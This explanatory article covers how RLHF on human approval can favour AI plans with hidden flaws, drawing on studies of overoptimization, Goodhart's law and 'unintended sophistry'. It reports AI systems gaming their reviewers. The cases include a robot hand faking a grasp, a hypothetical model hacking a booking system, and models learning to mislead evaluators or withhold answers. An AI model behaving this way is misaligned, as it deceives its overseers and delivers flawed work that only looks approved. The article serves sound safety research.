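# Optimizing AI planners for human approval as a source of convincing but flawed plans

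## What does it mean to train a planner on human approval?

An AI planner is a system that proposes a plan for someone else to approve and carry out, such as a construction schedule, a set of changes to a company's software or the design of a drug trial. A reviewer, who may be a person or another AI system, accepts or rejects the plan, usually with limited time and information. Training a planner on reviewers' judgments makes it more likely to propose plans that resemble approved ones and less likely to propose plans that resemble rejected ones. The training therefore favours whatever makes reviewers approve. This is often the quality of the plan but sometimes only the appearance of quality, and the difference matters most when reviewers cannot check the plan.

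### Who proposes, who approves, who executes

Eric Drexler, of Oxford's Centre for the Governance of AI, proposed this division of labour as a general pattern for consequential work and called it the "open agency" model. Generative models produce many candidate plans, critics help people choose among them, and other agents carry out the chosen plan in small steps, with budgets and schedules. He contrasted this with a single AI agent that plans and acts inside one opaque process. His terms describe roles, so one model could fill several. A related post, *Role Architectures*, also includes updating the plan as interim results come in.

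AI planners are appealing largely because people can read a plan before it is carried out. Drexler notes that "poorly explained plans are good candidates for rejection". That is a sensible rule for reviewers, but it also means that a good explanation helps a plan win approval whether or not the plan is good.

Suppose a hospital asks a planner for a way to move its patient records to a new system over a weekend. In its plan, staff freeze the old system on Friday evening, copy the records on Saturday, check a sample on Sunday afternoon and open on the new system on Monday morning. If the checks fail, staff restore the old system from Friday's backup before the clinics open. Nobody has tested that restore, which would take thirty hours, and the schedule leaves twelve. The reviewer, an IT manager with one free hour on Thursday, looks for a rollback step, finds one and approves the plan. The untested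 restore is a *hidden flaw*, one that the reviewer's usual checks do not find.

The manager cannot wait for Monday's results, because the approval is needed before the migration can go ahead. Training has the same problem on a larger scale, since it needs judgments on thousands of plans and hospitals won't carry out thousands of migrations to provide them. In an interview on the podcast AXRP (2025), the researcher David Lindner said that in tasks with many steps, a reward for outcomes will often be zero for an intermediate plan, because the plan has not achieved anything yet. A separate approval reward can fill the gap with a forecast of how much good the step will do in the long run.

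This difficulty doesn't arise for some tasks, such as programming, where a computer can run a program against a set of tests within seconds. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), includes training on such "verifiable rewards" among the field's recent extensions. The only equivalent check for the hospital's plan is to carry it out, or at least rehearse it.

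### Reinforcement learning from human feedback, step by step

The standard way to train on approval is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to produce outputs that people, or a model of their judgments, rate highly. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) scaled the idea up to Atari games and simulated robots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied it to the language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. RLHF trains a planner the same way, with the task as the prompt and the plan as the output.

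Before training on human ratings, the model learns to imitate good answers. Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors, had them write examples of such answers, and fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with them. The result is the *base policy*, the model as it stands before training on ratings begins. A policy is the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over possible outputs.

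**Collecting ratings.** The base policy produces several outputs for the same prompt, and people say which they prefer. Liu and colleagues point out that people often find it much easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. Comparing can also be quick. Contractors working for Christiano and colleagues watched pairs of video clips one to two seconds long and took three to five seconds on an average pair. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 of these comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

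**Fitting a reward model.** People are too slow to rate every output that training will generate, so developers train a second model, the *reward model*, to predict their ratings and stand in for them. It assigns each output $y$ for a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$. The usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, ties these scores to the probability that a person prefers output $y_1$ to output $y_2$:

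$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))}}$$

A one-point lead means that people are expected to prefer the higher-scoring output about 73% of the time, and a two-point lead means about 88%. Developers adjust the reward model until its scores make the recorded choices as probable as possible. Only differences between scores matter, so adding ten points to every score for a prompt would change nothing. A high score for the hospital's plan is therefore a prediction that raters would prefer it to the alternatives, not an estimate of the chance that the migration will work.

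Christiano and colleagues assumed a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, because people slip at some constant rate even when the choice is easy. This accounts for random errors but not for a mistake that most raters make in the same direction. If raters reliably prefer the plan with the more confident rollback step, the fitting procedure cannot distinguish their mistake from a preference, and confident rollback steps get higher scores.

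**Training the policy.** The last step adjusts the policy so that its outputs score higher. The usual objective has two parts:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \tau\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\right)$$

The first part is the average score of the policy $\pi$'s outputs. The second is a penalty, weighted by $\tau$, for moving away from a reference policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, typically the base policy. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the two distributions differ. Without the penalty, Liu and colleagues warn, the policy may exploit weaknesses of the reward model instead of improving. The penalty limits *optimization pressure*, which is how strongly training favours highly rated outputs. But the penalty for a given divergence is the same whether the plans become better or only look better.

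The objective contains a task, a plan and a predicted rating, but nothing about what happens after someone carries out the plan. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts for this step, none with human labels, because the reward model supplied the ratings.

This pipeline has variants, but the training signal is still a rater's preference between two outputs. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), developers of production systems usually run the pipeline more than once, updating the preference data and the reward models as they go. Some replace human raters with a language model, which scales well but may pass on that model's biases. Others use direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model.

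Any account of RLHF's failures has to be consistent with the evidence that it works. Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark for truthfulness, InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3. The 85% figure measures human approval, which is also what the model was trained on. Ouyang and colleagues found a similar preference among contractors who had supplied no training data, which shows that the gain carries over to other raters. Testing whether the answers were right requires a measure like TruthfulQA.

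### True quality, the rating and the training reward

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF makes people accept more wrong answers. They named three quantities that are easy to confuse.

- True quality, $R^*$, is what the developers actually want, such as a correct answer or a plan that works. Establishing it typically takes several experts without a time limit, which is too expensive for large-scale training.
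- The reviewer's rating, $R^{\mathrm{human}}$, is what a person says about the output, usually under time pressure.
- The training reward, $R^{\mathrm{train}}$, is the automatic stand-in for that rating, usually the reward model's score.

Training directly optimizes only $R^{\mathrm{train}}$, in the hope that the other two rise with it. *Goodhart's law* is a general reason for doubt, since it holds that a measure that tracked quality tracks it less well once it becomes the target. RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* puts this more bluntly: "Optimizing a proxy hard enough always breaks it". The qualifier "hard enough" is important, because InstructGPT's gains on TruthfulQA suggest that moderate optimization of a decent proxy can improve actual quality too.

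In two cases from the 2017 work, the quantities diverged at different points. In the first, the researchers collected all their comparisons at the start of training on the video game Pong. The policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points without ever scoring any, which produced extremely long rallies that repeated the same sequence of events. Here $R^{\mathrm{train}}$ had diverged from $R^{\mathrm{human}}$, since any rater who watched a whole rally could see that something was wrong. The researchers concluded that human feedback has to continue during training.

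The other case, a simulated robot hand, comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the post that announced the research, and does not appear in the paper itself. The robot was supposed to grasp an object, but the policy placed the manipulator between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping it. This time $R^{\mathrm{human}}$ had diverged from $R^*$. More ratings from the same camera would have reinforced the false grasp, since the raters were honestly reporting what they saw. In the paper's robotics tasks, contractors were told to judge only events they actually witnessed in the clip, and a rater who followed that rule here would have approved the grasp in good faith. The researchers solved the problem by adding thick white lines that made depth easier to judge. OpenAI gave no figures for how often the behaviour arose.

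The hospital's untested restore is the same kind of problem as the robot hand, because the reviewer has only one view of the rollback step, the text of the plan.

The rating can also be less stable than a single symbol suggests. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that raters often have no settled preference and form one while rating, based on whatever stands out. When they removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on whether content was harmful flipped for 18.6% of prompts. It is uncertain how far this applies to plans, because harm is contested and value-laden, while whether a restore finishes in twelve hours is a question of fact. The researchers also grant that raters probably do have stable preferences when one output is clearly better. But a hurried manager reading an unfamiliar migration plan may well be judging it by whatever stands out on the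 page.

### The false-acceptance rate

Suppose reviewers judge 100 plans and experts later establish which were sound. Every plan falls into one of four cells. The counts are invented.

| | Reviewer approves | Reviewer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Plan is sound | 40 (correct approval) | 10 (false rejection) |
| Plan is flawed | 15 (false acceptance) | 35 (correct rejection) |

The *false-acceptance rate* is the share of flawed plans that reviewers approve. It uses only the bottom row, where reviewers approved 15 of 50 plans, or 30%. Many papers, including the one by Wen and colleagues, call it the false positive rate.

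A different number comes from the left-hand column. Of the 55 approved plans, 15 are flawed, or 27%. That is the flawed share of approved plans, and it depends on how many flawed plans the planner proposes in the first place. If $f$ is the fraction of proposals that are flawed, $\alpha$ the false-acceptance rate and $s$ the fraction of sound plans that reviewers approve, then

$$\text{flawed share of approved plans} = \frac{f\alpha}{f\alpha + (1-f)s}$$

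Because $f$ can change at the same time as $\alpha$, the two measures can move in opposite directions:

| Invented batch of 100 plans | Flawed plans | Flawed plans approved | Sound plans approved | False-acceptance rate | Flawed share of approved plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original planner | 50 | 15 | 40 | 30% | 27% |
| Better planner with subtler flaws | 20 | 10 | 72 | 50% | 12% |
| Original planner on harder tasks, stricter reviewers | 80 | 20 | 16 | 25% | 56% |

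Approved plans are less likely to fail with the better planner, which is what matters to a hospital director. But review is now a weaker safeguard, because reviewers stop half of the flawed plans they see, down from 70%. On the harder tasks, reviewers catch a larger share of the flawed plans, yet more than half of the plans they approve are flawed.

The false-acceptance rate can rise because training taught the planner to disguise its errors. It can also rise because the planner merely stopped making obvious errors, since reviewers were always more likely to miss the subtle ones that remain. An experiment has to distinguish between these explanations.

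### One flaw, three possible histories

The line about restoring Friday's backup could have got into the hospital's plan in several ways, and its wording could be identical in each.

The line could be an ordinary mistake. People who write migration plans sometimes forget to rehearse the rollback, and a model that learned from their plans will sometimes omit that step too. In that case the base policy would have produced the line just as often, and training on approval merely failed to remove it.

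The flaw could also have survived because training selected for approval. Suppose the base policy sometimes writes that nobody has tested the restore, sometimes adds a rehearsal that delays the move by a week, and sometimes writes the confident line with no caveat. Hurried raters mark down the admission as a risk and the rehearsal as a delay, but they accept the confident line. The reward model is fitted to those judgments, and each update to the policy makes the confident line more common. This can happen without the planner representing the reviewer, or even the fact that the restore is untested. The "reward" is a number that determines how the training algorithm changes the model's weights, and the word doesn't imply that the planner wants approval. The robot hand fits this description, although OpenAI's post describes policies that "trick the evaluators".

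To deceive the manager deliberately, the planner would have to represent that nobody has tested the restore and that the manager would object, and leave the fact out for that reason.

Comparing plans can help show which history is true, though reading a single plan will not settle it. If the bare line is much more common after approval training than before it, and becomes rarer once raters start asking for a test log, selection is the likely explanation. If the planner mentions the missing test whenever it has evidence that the reviewer will find out anyway, and omits it otherwise, deception becomes more plausible. This pattern is not conclusive, because training can also select for wording that varies with the reviewer without any intent behind it.

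## How can approval training produce convincing flaws without any intent to deceive?

If reviewers catch some flaws more easily than others, approval training removes the flaws they catch and keeps the ones they miss. The flawed plans that remain are therefore harder to reject, whether or not the planner knows about the flaws. Simple arithmetic shows how this happens and when it makes the approved plans worse.

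### Selection by approval

Suppose a planner produces several types of plan. Type $i$ starts with a share $p_i$ of all its plans, and reviewers approve plans of that type with probability $a_i$. In each round, developers train the next version of the planner to produce the types in the proportions found among the approved plans. After $n$ rounds, the share of type $i$ is

$$p_i^{(n)} = \frac{p_i\, a_i^{\,n}}{\sum_j p_j\, a_j^{\,n}}$$

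The denominator only makes the shares add up to 100%. Whether a plan works affects the result only by changing the plan's chance of approval.

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 plans for routine tasks, 600 are sound, 300 have visible flaws and 100 have hidden flaws. Reviewers approve 90% of the sound plans, 10% of the visibly flawed ones and 85% of those with hidden flaws. That makes 540, 30 and 85 approved plans, or 655 in total, so after one round 82% of the planner's output is sound, up from 60%.

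The false-acceptance rate more than doubles, from 29% to 65%, although reviewers are exactly as good at spotting each kind of flaw as before. Most of the visible flaws are gone, so the remaining flawed plans are mostly the kind that reviewers miss. But flawed plans now make up 13% of approved plans, down from 18%, so a hospital would still be better off with this planner.

The table compares this case with two others. In case B the tasks are hard, so few plans are sound to begin with. In case C the tasks are routine again, but sound plans lose some approvals because they state their risks, while plans with hidden flaws gain some because they look cleaner.

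| | A: routine tasks | B: hard tasks | C: candour costs approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting shares (sound / visible flaw / hidden flaw) | 60 / 30 / 10% | 5 / 80 / 15% | 60 / 30 / 10% |
| Approval rates (same order) | 90 / 10 / 85% | 90 / 10 / 85% | 80 / 10 / 95% |
| Sound plans, before and after one round | 60% → 82% | 5% → 18% | 60% → 79% |
| False-acceptance rate | 29% → 65% | 22% → 56% | 31% → 75% |
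| Flawed share of approved plans | 18% → 13% | 82% → 74% | 21% → 20% |
| Plans both flawed and approved, out of all plans | 11.5% → 11.5% | 21% → 46% | 12.5% → 15% |

On the hard tasks, one round of training raises the approval rate from 25% to 62% and more than triples the share of sound plans. It also raises the share of plans with hidden flaws from 15% to 50%, so a client who carries out every approved plan carries out more than twice as many flawed ones as before. Further rounds make this worse before they make it better. Approved but flawed plans reach about 61% of the total after three rounds, and sound plans don't outnumber those with hidden flaws until round 20.

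When candour makes approval less likely, more training never fixes the problem. The share of sound plans rises to 80% after two rounds and then falls. By round 11, plans with hidden flaws outnumber sound ones, and by round 20 only 16% of plans are sound. The approval rate rises in every round, from 61% at the start to 93%, so a developer who watched only approvals would think the planner was steadily improving.

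In the long run, the type of plan with the highest approval rate wins, however small the difference in approval. Each round multiplies the ratio of hidden flaws to sound plans by the ratio of their approval rates, which is 0.94 in cases A and B and 1.19 in case C. The starting shares determine only how long the better-approved type takes to win. If reviewers of the hard tasks approved 60% of hidden flaws instead of 85%, sound plans would be ahead by round 3.

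The false-acceptance rate rises in all three cases for a general reason. If $\alpha$ is the current rate and $\mathrm{Var}(a)$ is the variance of the approval probabilities among flawed plans, the rate after one more round is

$$\alpha' = \alpha + \frac{\mathrm{Var}(a)}{\alpha}$$

A variance can't be negative, so in this model the rate never falls, and it rises whenever reviewers find some flaws easier to spot than others. An experiment like Wen and colleagues' could therefore show a higher false-acceptance rate after training even if the planner had learned nothing about its reviewers. Shapira and colleagues prove a similar covariance theorem for sycophancy.

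### From rounds of approval to RLHF

Developers don't usually train in such tidy rounds, but the same formula describes the ideal result of RLHF if the score $r$ is the logarithm of the approval probability $a$. The policy that best balances the score against a divergence penalty of weight $\tau$ gives each output a probability proportional to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}$. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) uses this "exponential tilting" as an idealized form of reinforcement learning. With the logarithmic score, the factor $e^{r/\tau}$ becomes $a^{1/\tau}$, so a penalty of weight $1/11$ has the same effect as eleven rounds of selection.

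Under the Bradley–Terry model, such scores mean that raters prefer one plan to another with probability $a_1/(a_1+a_2)$. In case C, they prefer the plan with the hidden flaw to the plan that admits its risks 54% of the time. If the penalty is weak enough, even this small preference makes plans with hidden flaws the majority.

The formula only changes the proportions of plan types that the base policy already produces. In real training, updating a model's weights for one task can also change its behaviour on other tasks and combine existing behaviours into new ones. The formula also assumes that reviewers stay the same, but real reviewers may learn to recognise a trick after seeing it repeatedly.

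In *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, a talk about her work on AI safety at Google DeepMind, Dragan (2024) described two hypothetical cases of this kind. In one, a model writes code that passes its tests but has subtle problems that only appear after deployment. Reviewers struggle to catch these problems, so they deploy the code, and the reward model learns to favour code that gets deployed, whether or not it does what people want. In the other, a user asks for a table at a fully booked restaurant. The model hacks the booking system and puts the user's name on someone else's reservation, and the user sees a reservation and gives a thumbs up.

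Dragan then described a more worrying possibility, that a capable model could know people would object to what it is doing and hide it because that is the only way to keep doing it. Selection can reward the booking hack even when the model doesn't know that people would object.

### The overoptimization curve

In case C, quality rises for two rounds and then falls while approval keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this pattern in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They called it *overoptimization*, which means continuing to raise a score after true quality has started to fall.

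Collecting enough human ratings would have cost too much, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgment. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller proxy reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized a GPT-3 policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's score.

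They did this in two ways. Reinforcement learning changed the policy's weights. *Best-of-N* sampling left the weights alone, drew N outputs and kept the one with the highest proxy score. With $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy, these formulas fitted the gold score $R$:

$$R_{\mathrm{BoN}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad\qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

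Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are fitted constants, and $\alpha$ is unrelated to the false-acceptance rate. Roughly, $\alpha$ describes how quickly quality improves at first, and $\beta$ describes how strongly further optimization counteracts that improvement. For best-of-N, the gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$ and returns to its starting value at $d = \alpha/\beta$. For reinforcement learning, it peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$.

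Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 before running an experiment up to N = 60,000, where it still held. The extrapolation is smaller than it looks, because the divergence, $\log N - (N-1)/N$, grows only from about 6 to 10 between those two values of N.

Larger proxies and more comparisons led to better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. The KL penalty did no better than stopping training early, though the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings.

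The experiment can't show how reviewers are fooled, because it treated the gold model's verdict as the truth. Gao and colleagues name this as the study's main limitation and mention the robot hand that only appeared to grasp a ball. If the gold model stood in for the hospital's IT manager, a plan that confidently described an untested restore would get a high gold score. The study measures the gap between $R^{\mathrm{train}}$ and a stand-in for $R^{\mathrm{human}}$, and any gap between $R^{\mathrm{human}}$ and $R^*$ is additional.

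That work used GPT-3 models and is now mainly of historical interest as the first careful measurement of the pattern, which has kept appearing in newer setups. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted the reinforcement learning formula to methods that train no separate reward model, using GPT-4's judgments to measure quality. In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), the reward came from a rubric listing criteria for a good answer. When the researchers trained a model on medical questions and tested it on a different set, its gold score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 before declining, while the proxy score rose to 72%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak within 600 steps.

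Aouad and colleagues studied how much additional preference data helps. They repeated the 2022 design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and varied the number of comparisons $M$ from 600 to 300,000. The best gold score achievable by tuning N grew very slowly, roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. If the gain were proportional to that quantity, this 500-fold increase in data would increase the gain by only about 40%. Growth with $\log M$ fitted the smallest proxy almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slowness. Their theory also implies that the divergence a developer can safely allow grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

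A better reward model may help less than its test results suggest. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that reward models which reason before scoring beat answer-only models on validation tests, but that this advantage shrinks and often reverses once a policy trains against them. It also reports diminishing gains from retraining the reward model on fresh feedback. Gao and colleagues had earlier derived, under simplifying assumptions, that $k$ rounds of retraining add $\beta d \log k$ to the final score, so the second round adds more than six times as much as the tenth.

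### Why a good measure stops working

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) distinguish four ways that optimizing a proxy can break its link to the goal. For a planner, the proxy is the reviewers' approval and the goal is a plan that works.

*Regressional Goodhart* comes from noise in the measure. Suppose a city asks for 50 schedules for repairing a bridge and picks the one with the highest rating. The winner is probably good, but it probably also got a generous rater. If luck varies as much as quality does, and both follow normal distributions, a schedule rated two points above average is on average only one point better than average. That is still better than a schedule picked at random. Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid this effect. *Embedded Agency* (2019) calls it the easiest kind to beat because one can "just use Bayes",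 which here means expecting the winner to be worse than its rating. Both are right, because lowering the estimate makes it more accurate but doesn't remove the noise.

*Extremal Goodhart* happens when optimization pushes plans outside the range where the proxy worked. Among ordinary construction plans, those with eight listed risks may well be better than those with two, but training on approval might produce plans with eighty, which no site manager could use. The proxy may fail there because it was too simple, like a straight line fitted to the early part of a curve, or because the world changes past some threshold. Adding crews speeds up a building project until the site is full, then slows it down. *Embedded Agency* points out that such sharp changes are harder to anticipate than noise.

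*Causal Goodhart* happens when someone changes the proxy, or something connected to it, without changing the goal. Careful engineers tend to cite test standards in their plans, so reviewers come to trust plans with citations. A planner trained to add citations will win that trust without doing the tests. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) describes a real example from work by Wahi (2026), in which a prompt change raised a model's score for matching the expected rationale from 23.1% to 80.0%. The model had started to copy the vocabulary of the expected answers but was no more precise at identifying defects.

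*Adversarial Goodhart* requires another agent with goals of its own. A backup supplier who learns that the hospital's planner ranks suppliers by promised restore time could quote four hours for a restore that takes thirty. The planner could also be the adversary if it had a goal that reviewers would reject and wrote its plans to get past them. Manheim and Garrabrant include cases where an incentive creates the problem, as in the story that people in colonial India bred cobras because officials paid for dead ones.

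Only adversarial Goodhart requires an adversary. Noise and extreme values cause problems even when someone just picks the highest-rated plan from a set. Causal Goodhart requires an intervention, and approval training is one because it changes how the planner writes plans. Gao and colleagues attributed the downturn in their curves mainly to extremal Goodhart, because simple noise would have slowed the gains without reversing them. They considered their models too weak for adversarial strategies and warned against extrapolating their formulas to models capable of them.

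### Rare errors with enormous scores

The damage also depends on how extreme the proxy's errors can get. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, write the proxy score as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is true utility and $X$ is error. Error is *heavy-tailed* if the chance of a very large error shrinks more slowly than any exponential, or formally if

$$\lim_{x \to \infty} e^{tx}\, P(X > x) = \infty \quad \text{for all } t > 0.$$

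If the error in the proxy score is heavy-tailed and true utility is not, some policies provably get an arbitrarily high proxy score with no more true utility than the base policy. These policies can also stay arbitrarily close to the base policy in KL divergence, so the KL penalty meant to prevent them has little effect.

For example, suppose the chance of an error above $x$ is $1/x^3$, for $x$ of at least 1. The base policy then makes an error above 10,000 once in a trillion outputs. Suppose a new policy makes such an error once in a thousand outputs and otherwise behaves like the base policy. Its average score is about 15 points higher, though its divergence from the base policy is only 0.02. If the errors followed a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, the same divergence could raise the average error by at most 0.2. A planner like the new policy would write ordinary plans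 nearly all the time and very occasionally one whose odd features earn an absurdly high score.

If the errors are light-tailed and independent of true quality, weakening the penalty raises true utility without limit. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, likewise prove that the tail of the gap between measure and goal determines whether heavy optimization is useless for the goal or harmful to it.

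Kwa and colleagues tested which kind of error real reward models make, using two open models with about 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On 16,000 texts written by a language model, the larger one's scores looked roughly normally distributed, which suggests light tails. A search for token sequences with extreme scores found only modest rewards, on sequences so improbable that no policy could exploit them without moving far from the model it started as. The search was limited, and scores are indirect evidence about errors. The researchers also don't think training would usually find their worst case.

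Light tails make the 2022 results puzzling, because light-tailed errors that are independent of quality shouldn't cause any decline. Kwa and colleagues think the errors do depend on quality, so that the outputs the proxy overrates tend to be bad. In their example, the proxy is right on average at every level of quality and makes errors only on middling outputs. The highest scores then go to middling outputs that the proxy happened to overrate, however strong the selection. Reviewers could easily behave like this, recognizing a superb or hopeless migration plan at once and guessing about everything in between.

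The severity of the problem also depends on the optimization method. Best-of-N can make any output at most N times as likely, so raising a fluke's probability from one in a trillion to one in a thousand would take at least a billion samples. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that best-of-N avoids the severe form of the problem for a broad class of reward distributions, including some heavy-tailed ones, but not the power law in the example above.

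But best-of-N can still go wrong with perfectly normal distributions. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) considers correct answers whose scores have mean $\mu_c$ and standard deviation $\sigma_c$, and wrong answers with $\mu_w$ and $\sigma_w$. If correct answers score higher on average but the scores of wrong answers vary more, a larger N helps at first and hurts later. The wrong answers catch up at roughly

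$$n^\star = \exp\!\left(\frac{(\mu_c - \mu_w)^2}{2(\sigma_w - \sigma_c)^2}\right)$$

With a gap of two points between the means and 0.5 between the standard deviations, $n^\star$ is about 3,000. Halving the gap between the means lowers it to about 7, although the formula is only a rough guide for numbers that small. This is a plausible description of plans. Most flawed plans look worse than sound ones, but a few look better than any sound plan could, because a sound plan has to mention the real difficulties. A reviewer who picks the best of five plans may do well, but an automated search for the highest score among 10,000 would mostly find those few flawed plans.

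The rise and fall is therefore one of several possible results. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* lists others that Khalaf and colleagues derived in 2025, including steady improvement, immediate decline, and decline followed by recovery. The paper also notes that a proxy which overrates everything by the same amount does no harm, because it still ranks outputs correctly. Likewise, multiplying every approval rate by the same factor does not change the result of the selection formula. Generally lenient reviewers are therefore much less of a problem for training than reviewers who are lenient about one kind of flaw.

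*Better Call Reward* (2026) found that a model trained on legal questions began to lose accuracy almost immediately. Between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the training reward rose while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. The divergence from the base policy was still below 0.01, so a KL limit would have given no warning. By the end, accuracy on a larger test set had fallen by 43 percentage points, while the answers looked more like a lawyer's work, with more citations, more legal jargon and an average of 86 more words. The paper describes the behaviour as strategic abstention, so some of the lost accuracy presumably comes from answers the model withheld.

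### When the ratings themselves are unreliable

Everything so far assumes that a rating records what the rater thinks. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) tested this assumption with an experiment on *choice blindness*, the failure to notice that someone has switched one's choice. Fifty online participants each compared 20 pairs of AI answers. On four trials each, the page where they justified their choice showed the answer they had rejected, under a heading that labeled it as the one they had selected.

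Participants failed to notice 91% of the 200 swaps (95% confidence interval 86–94%). One participant had chosen an answer that linked the name Lucifer to the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other answer, which said that Lucifer *is* a planet, for its "specific and accurate information".

The result bears more directly on written justifications than on preference data. If people can give fluent reasons for a choice they never made, a reviewer's written reasons for approving a plan are weak evidence of how carefully they checked it. The 91% is not an error rate for preference data, because nobody swaps raters' choices in ordinary RLHF, and someone can choose well and then forget the choice, especially when the page shows only one of two unfamiliar texts.

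AI judges had a related weakness. Nine of the fifteen language models that Wu tested almost always objected when told that they had preferred the answer they had rejected. But some of them apparently caught the error just by rereading their own explanations. DeepSeek-R1 accepted 1.5% of the false attributions when its first reply included an explanation, and 51.7% when it contained only a choice.

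Wu then swapped the preferred and rejected labels in part of a large preference dataset, trained reward models on the altered data and used them to pick the best of up to 64 answers. A reward model trained on the original labels served as the gold standard for judging the selected answers, so no people judged them. With half the labels swapped, this selection did no better than picking an answer at random, yet the scores from the reward models trained on altered data kept rising as the number of candidate answers grew.

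Swapping half the labels at random makes them uninformative, so it is unsurprising that selection stopped working. The rising score is the more useful finding. A rising proxy score shows that optimization is happening, but it doesn't show whether the outputs are getting better. The highest of 64 scores will nearly always exceed the highest of two, whatever the scores measure. If the scores were random numbers from a normal distribution, the highest of 64 would be about 2.3 standard deviations above average.

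Milder corruption was hard to detect with the usual test of a reward model, which measures how often it agrees with held-out preferences. Swapping 10% of the labels lowered this accuracy by less than one percentage point. The average gap between the scores of preferred and rejected answers was more sensitive. It halved when Wu swapped between a sixth and a third of the labels, depending on the model.

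Which labels were wrong also mattered a great deal. In Wu's experiment, swapping the labels on the 30% of pairs with the clearest preferences left the reward signal largely intact, while swapping the 30% with the closest preferences nearly destroyed it. Aouad and colleagues added random noise that changed a third of their labels, also mostly on close pairs, and still found roughly the same slow growth with more data. Their result differed because random mistakes on close pairs cancel out over many comparisons. Wu's swaps made every close pair wrong, so more data of that kind would only have reinforced the error.

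A sound plan and a plan with a hidden flaw are almost by definition a close pair, because reviewers can't tell them apart with their usual checks. If reviewers guess at random between them, approval training mostly fails to remove the hidden flaws. If reviewers are swayed by something irrelevant to quality, such as a tidier risk section, their errors consistently favor plans with that feature, and the result is case C. Ghafouri and colleagues found signs of this kind of bias in ratings of harmful content, where removing the most inconsistent raters moved the average rating by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. Purely random inconsistency would have left the average roughly unchanged.

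## Does RLHF make human evaluators accept more wrong answers?

In the best-known experiment on this question, RLHF made people accept wrong answers much more often. Wen and colleagues showed people answers that language models gave before and after RLHF, which had barely made the models more accurate. Three other researchers later examined the code and found that, during training, the models could not see most of the information they needed to answer correctly. Nobody appears to have repeated the part of the study with human evaluators since.

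Wen and colleagues use the term *unintended sophistry* for cases where a model gets better at convincing evaluators of wrong answers as a side effect of ordinary training. Earlier studies of misleading models had mostly produced the behaviour on purpose, for example by prompting a model to deceive people or by fine-tuning it to write flawed code. "Unintended" describes only the developers' intentions, not the model's.

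### Tasks that a computer can check and a hurried person can't

The experiment needed tasks where a computer could easily establish the true quality of an answer but a person would find it hard to judge quickly. One task used reading questions from QuALITY, about passages averaging about 5,000 tokens. The model saw a question with two possible answers, chose one and wrote an argument for it. Three to five people working without a time limit had determined the right answer, and the other option was the wrong answer that had received the most votes. The second task used programming problems from APPS. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test for its problem, 34 on average.

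The models were small, with 7 billion parameters each. Wen and colleagues first fine-tuned them to imitate good arguments or programs and then trained them with reinforcement learning against one of three rewards:

- **Task-specific reward (reading).** A reward model learned to imitate people's judgments of arguments about QuALITY questions. Those people had worked without a time limit.
- **General reward (reading).** A reward model learned from about 39,000 comparisons on Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare the answers of two AI models.
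- **Simple tests (programming).** A program earned the reward if it passed the two easiest tests for its problem.

The programming rule was meant to imitate a human reviewer. In a pilot, evaluators checked each program with an average of 2.4 simple tests of their own. The rule's verdicts correlated with the evaluators' at 0.59, close to the correlation between different evaluators' verdicts (0.63) and higher than the correlation between true correctness and the evaluators' verdicts (0.49).

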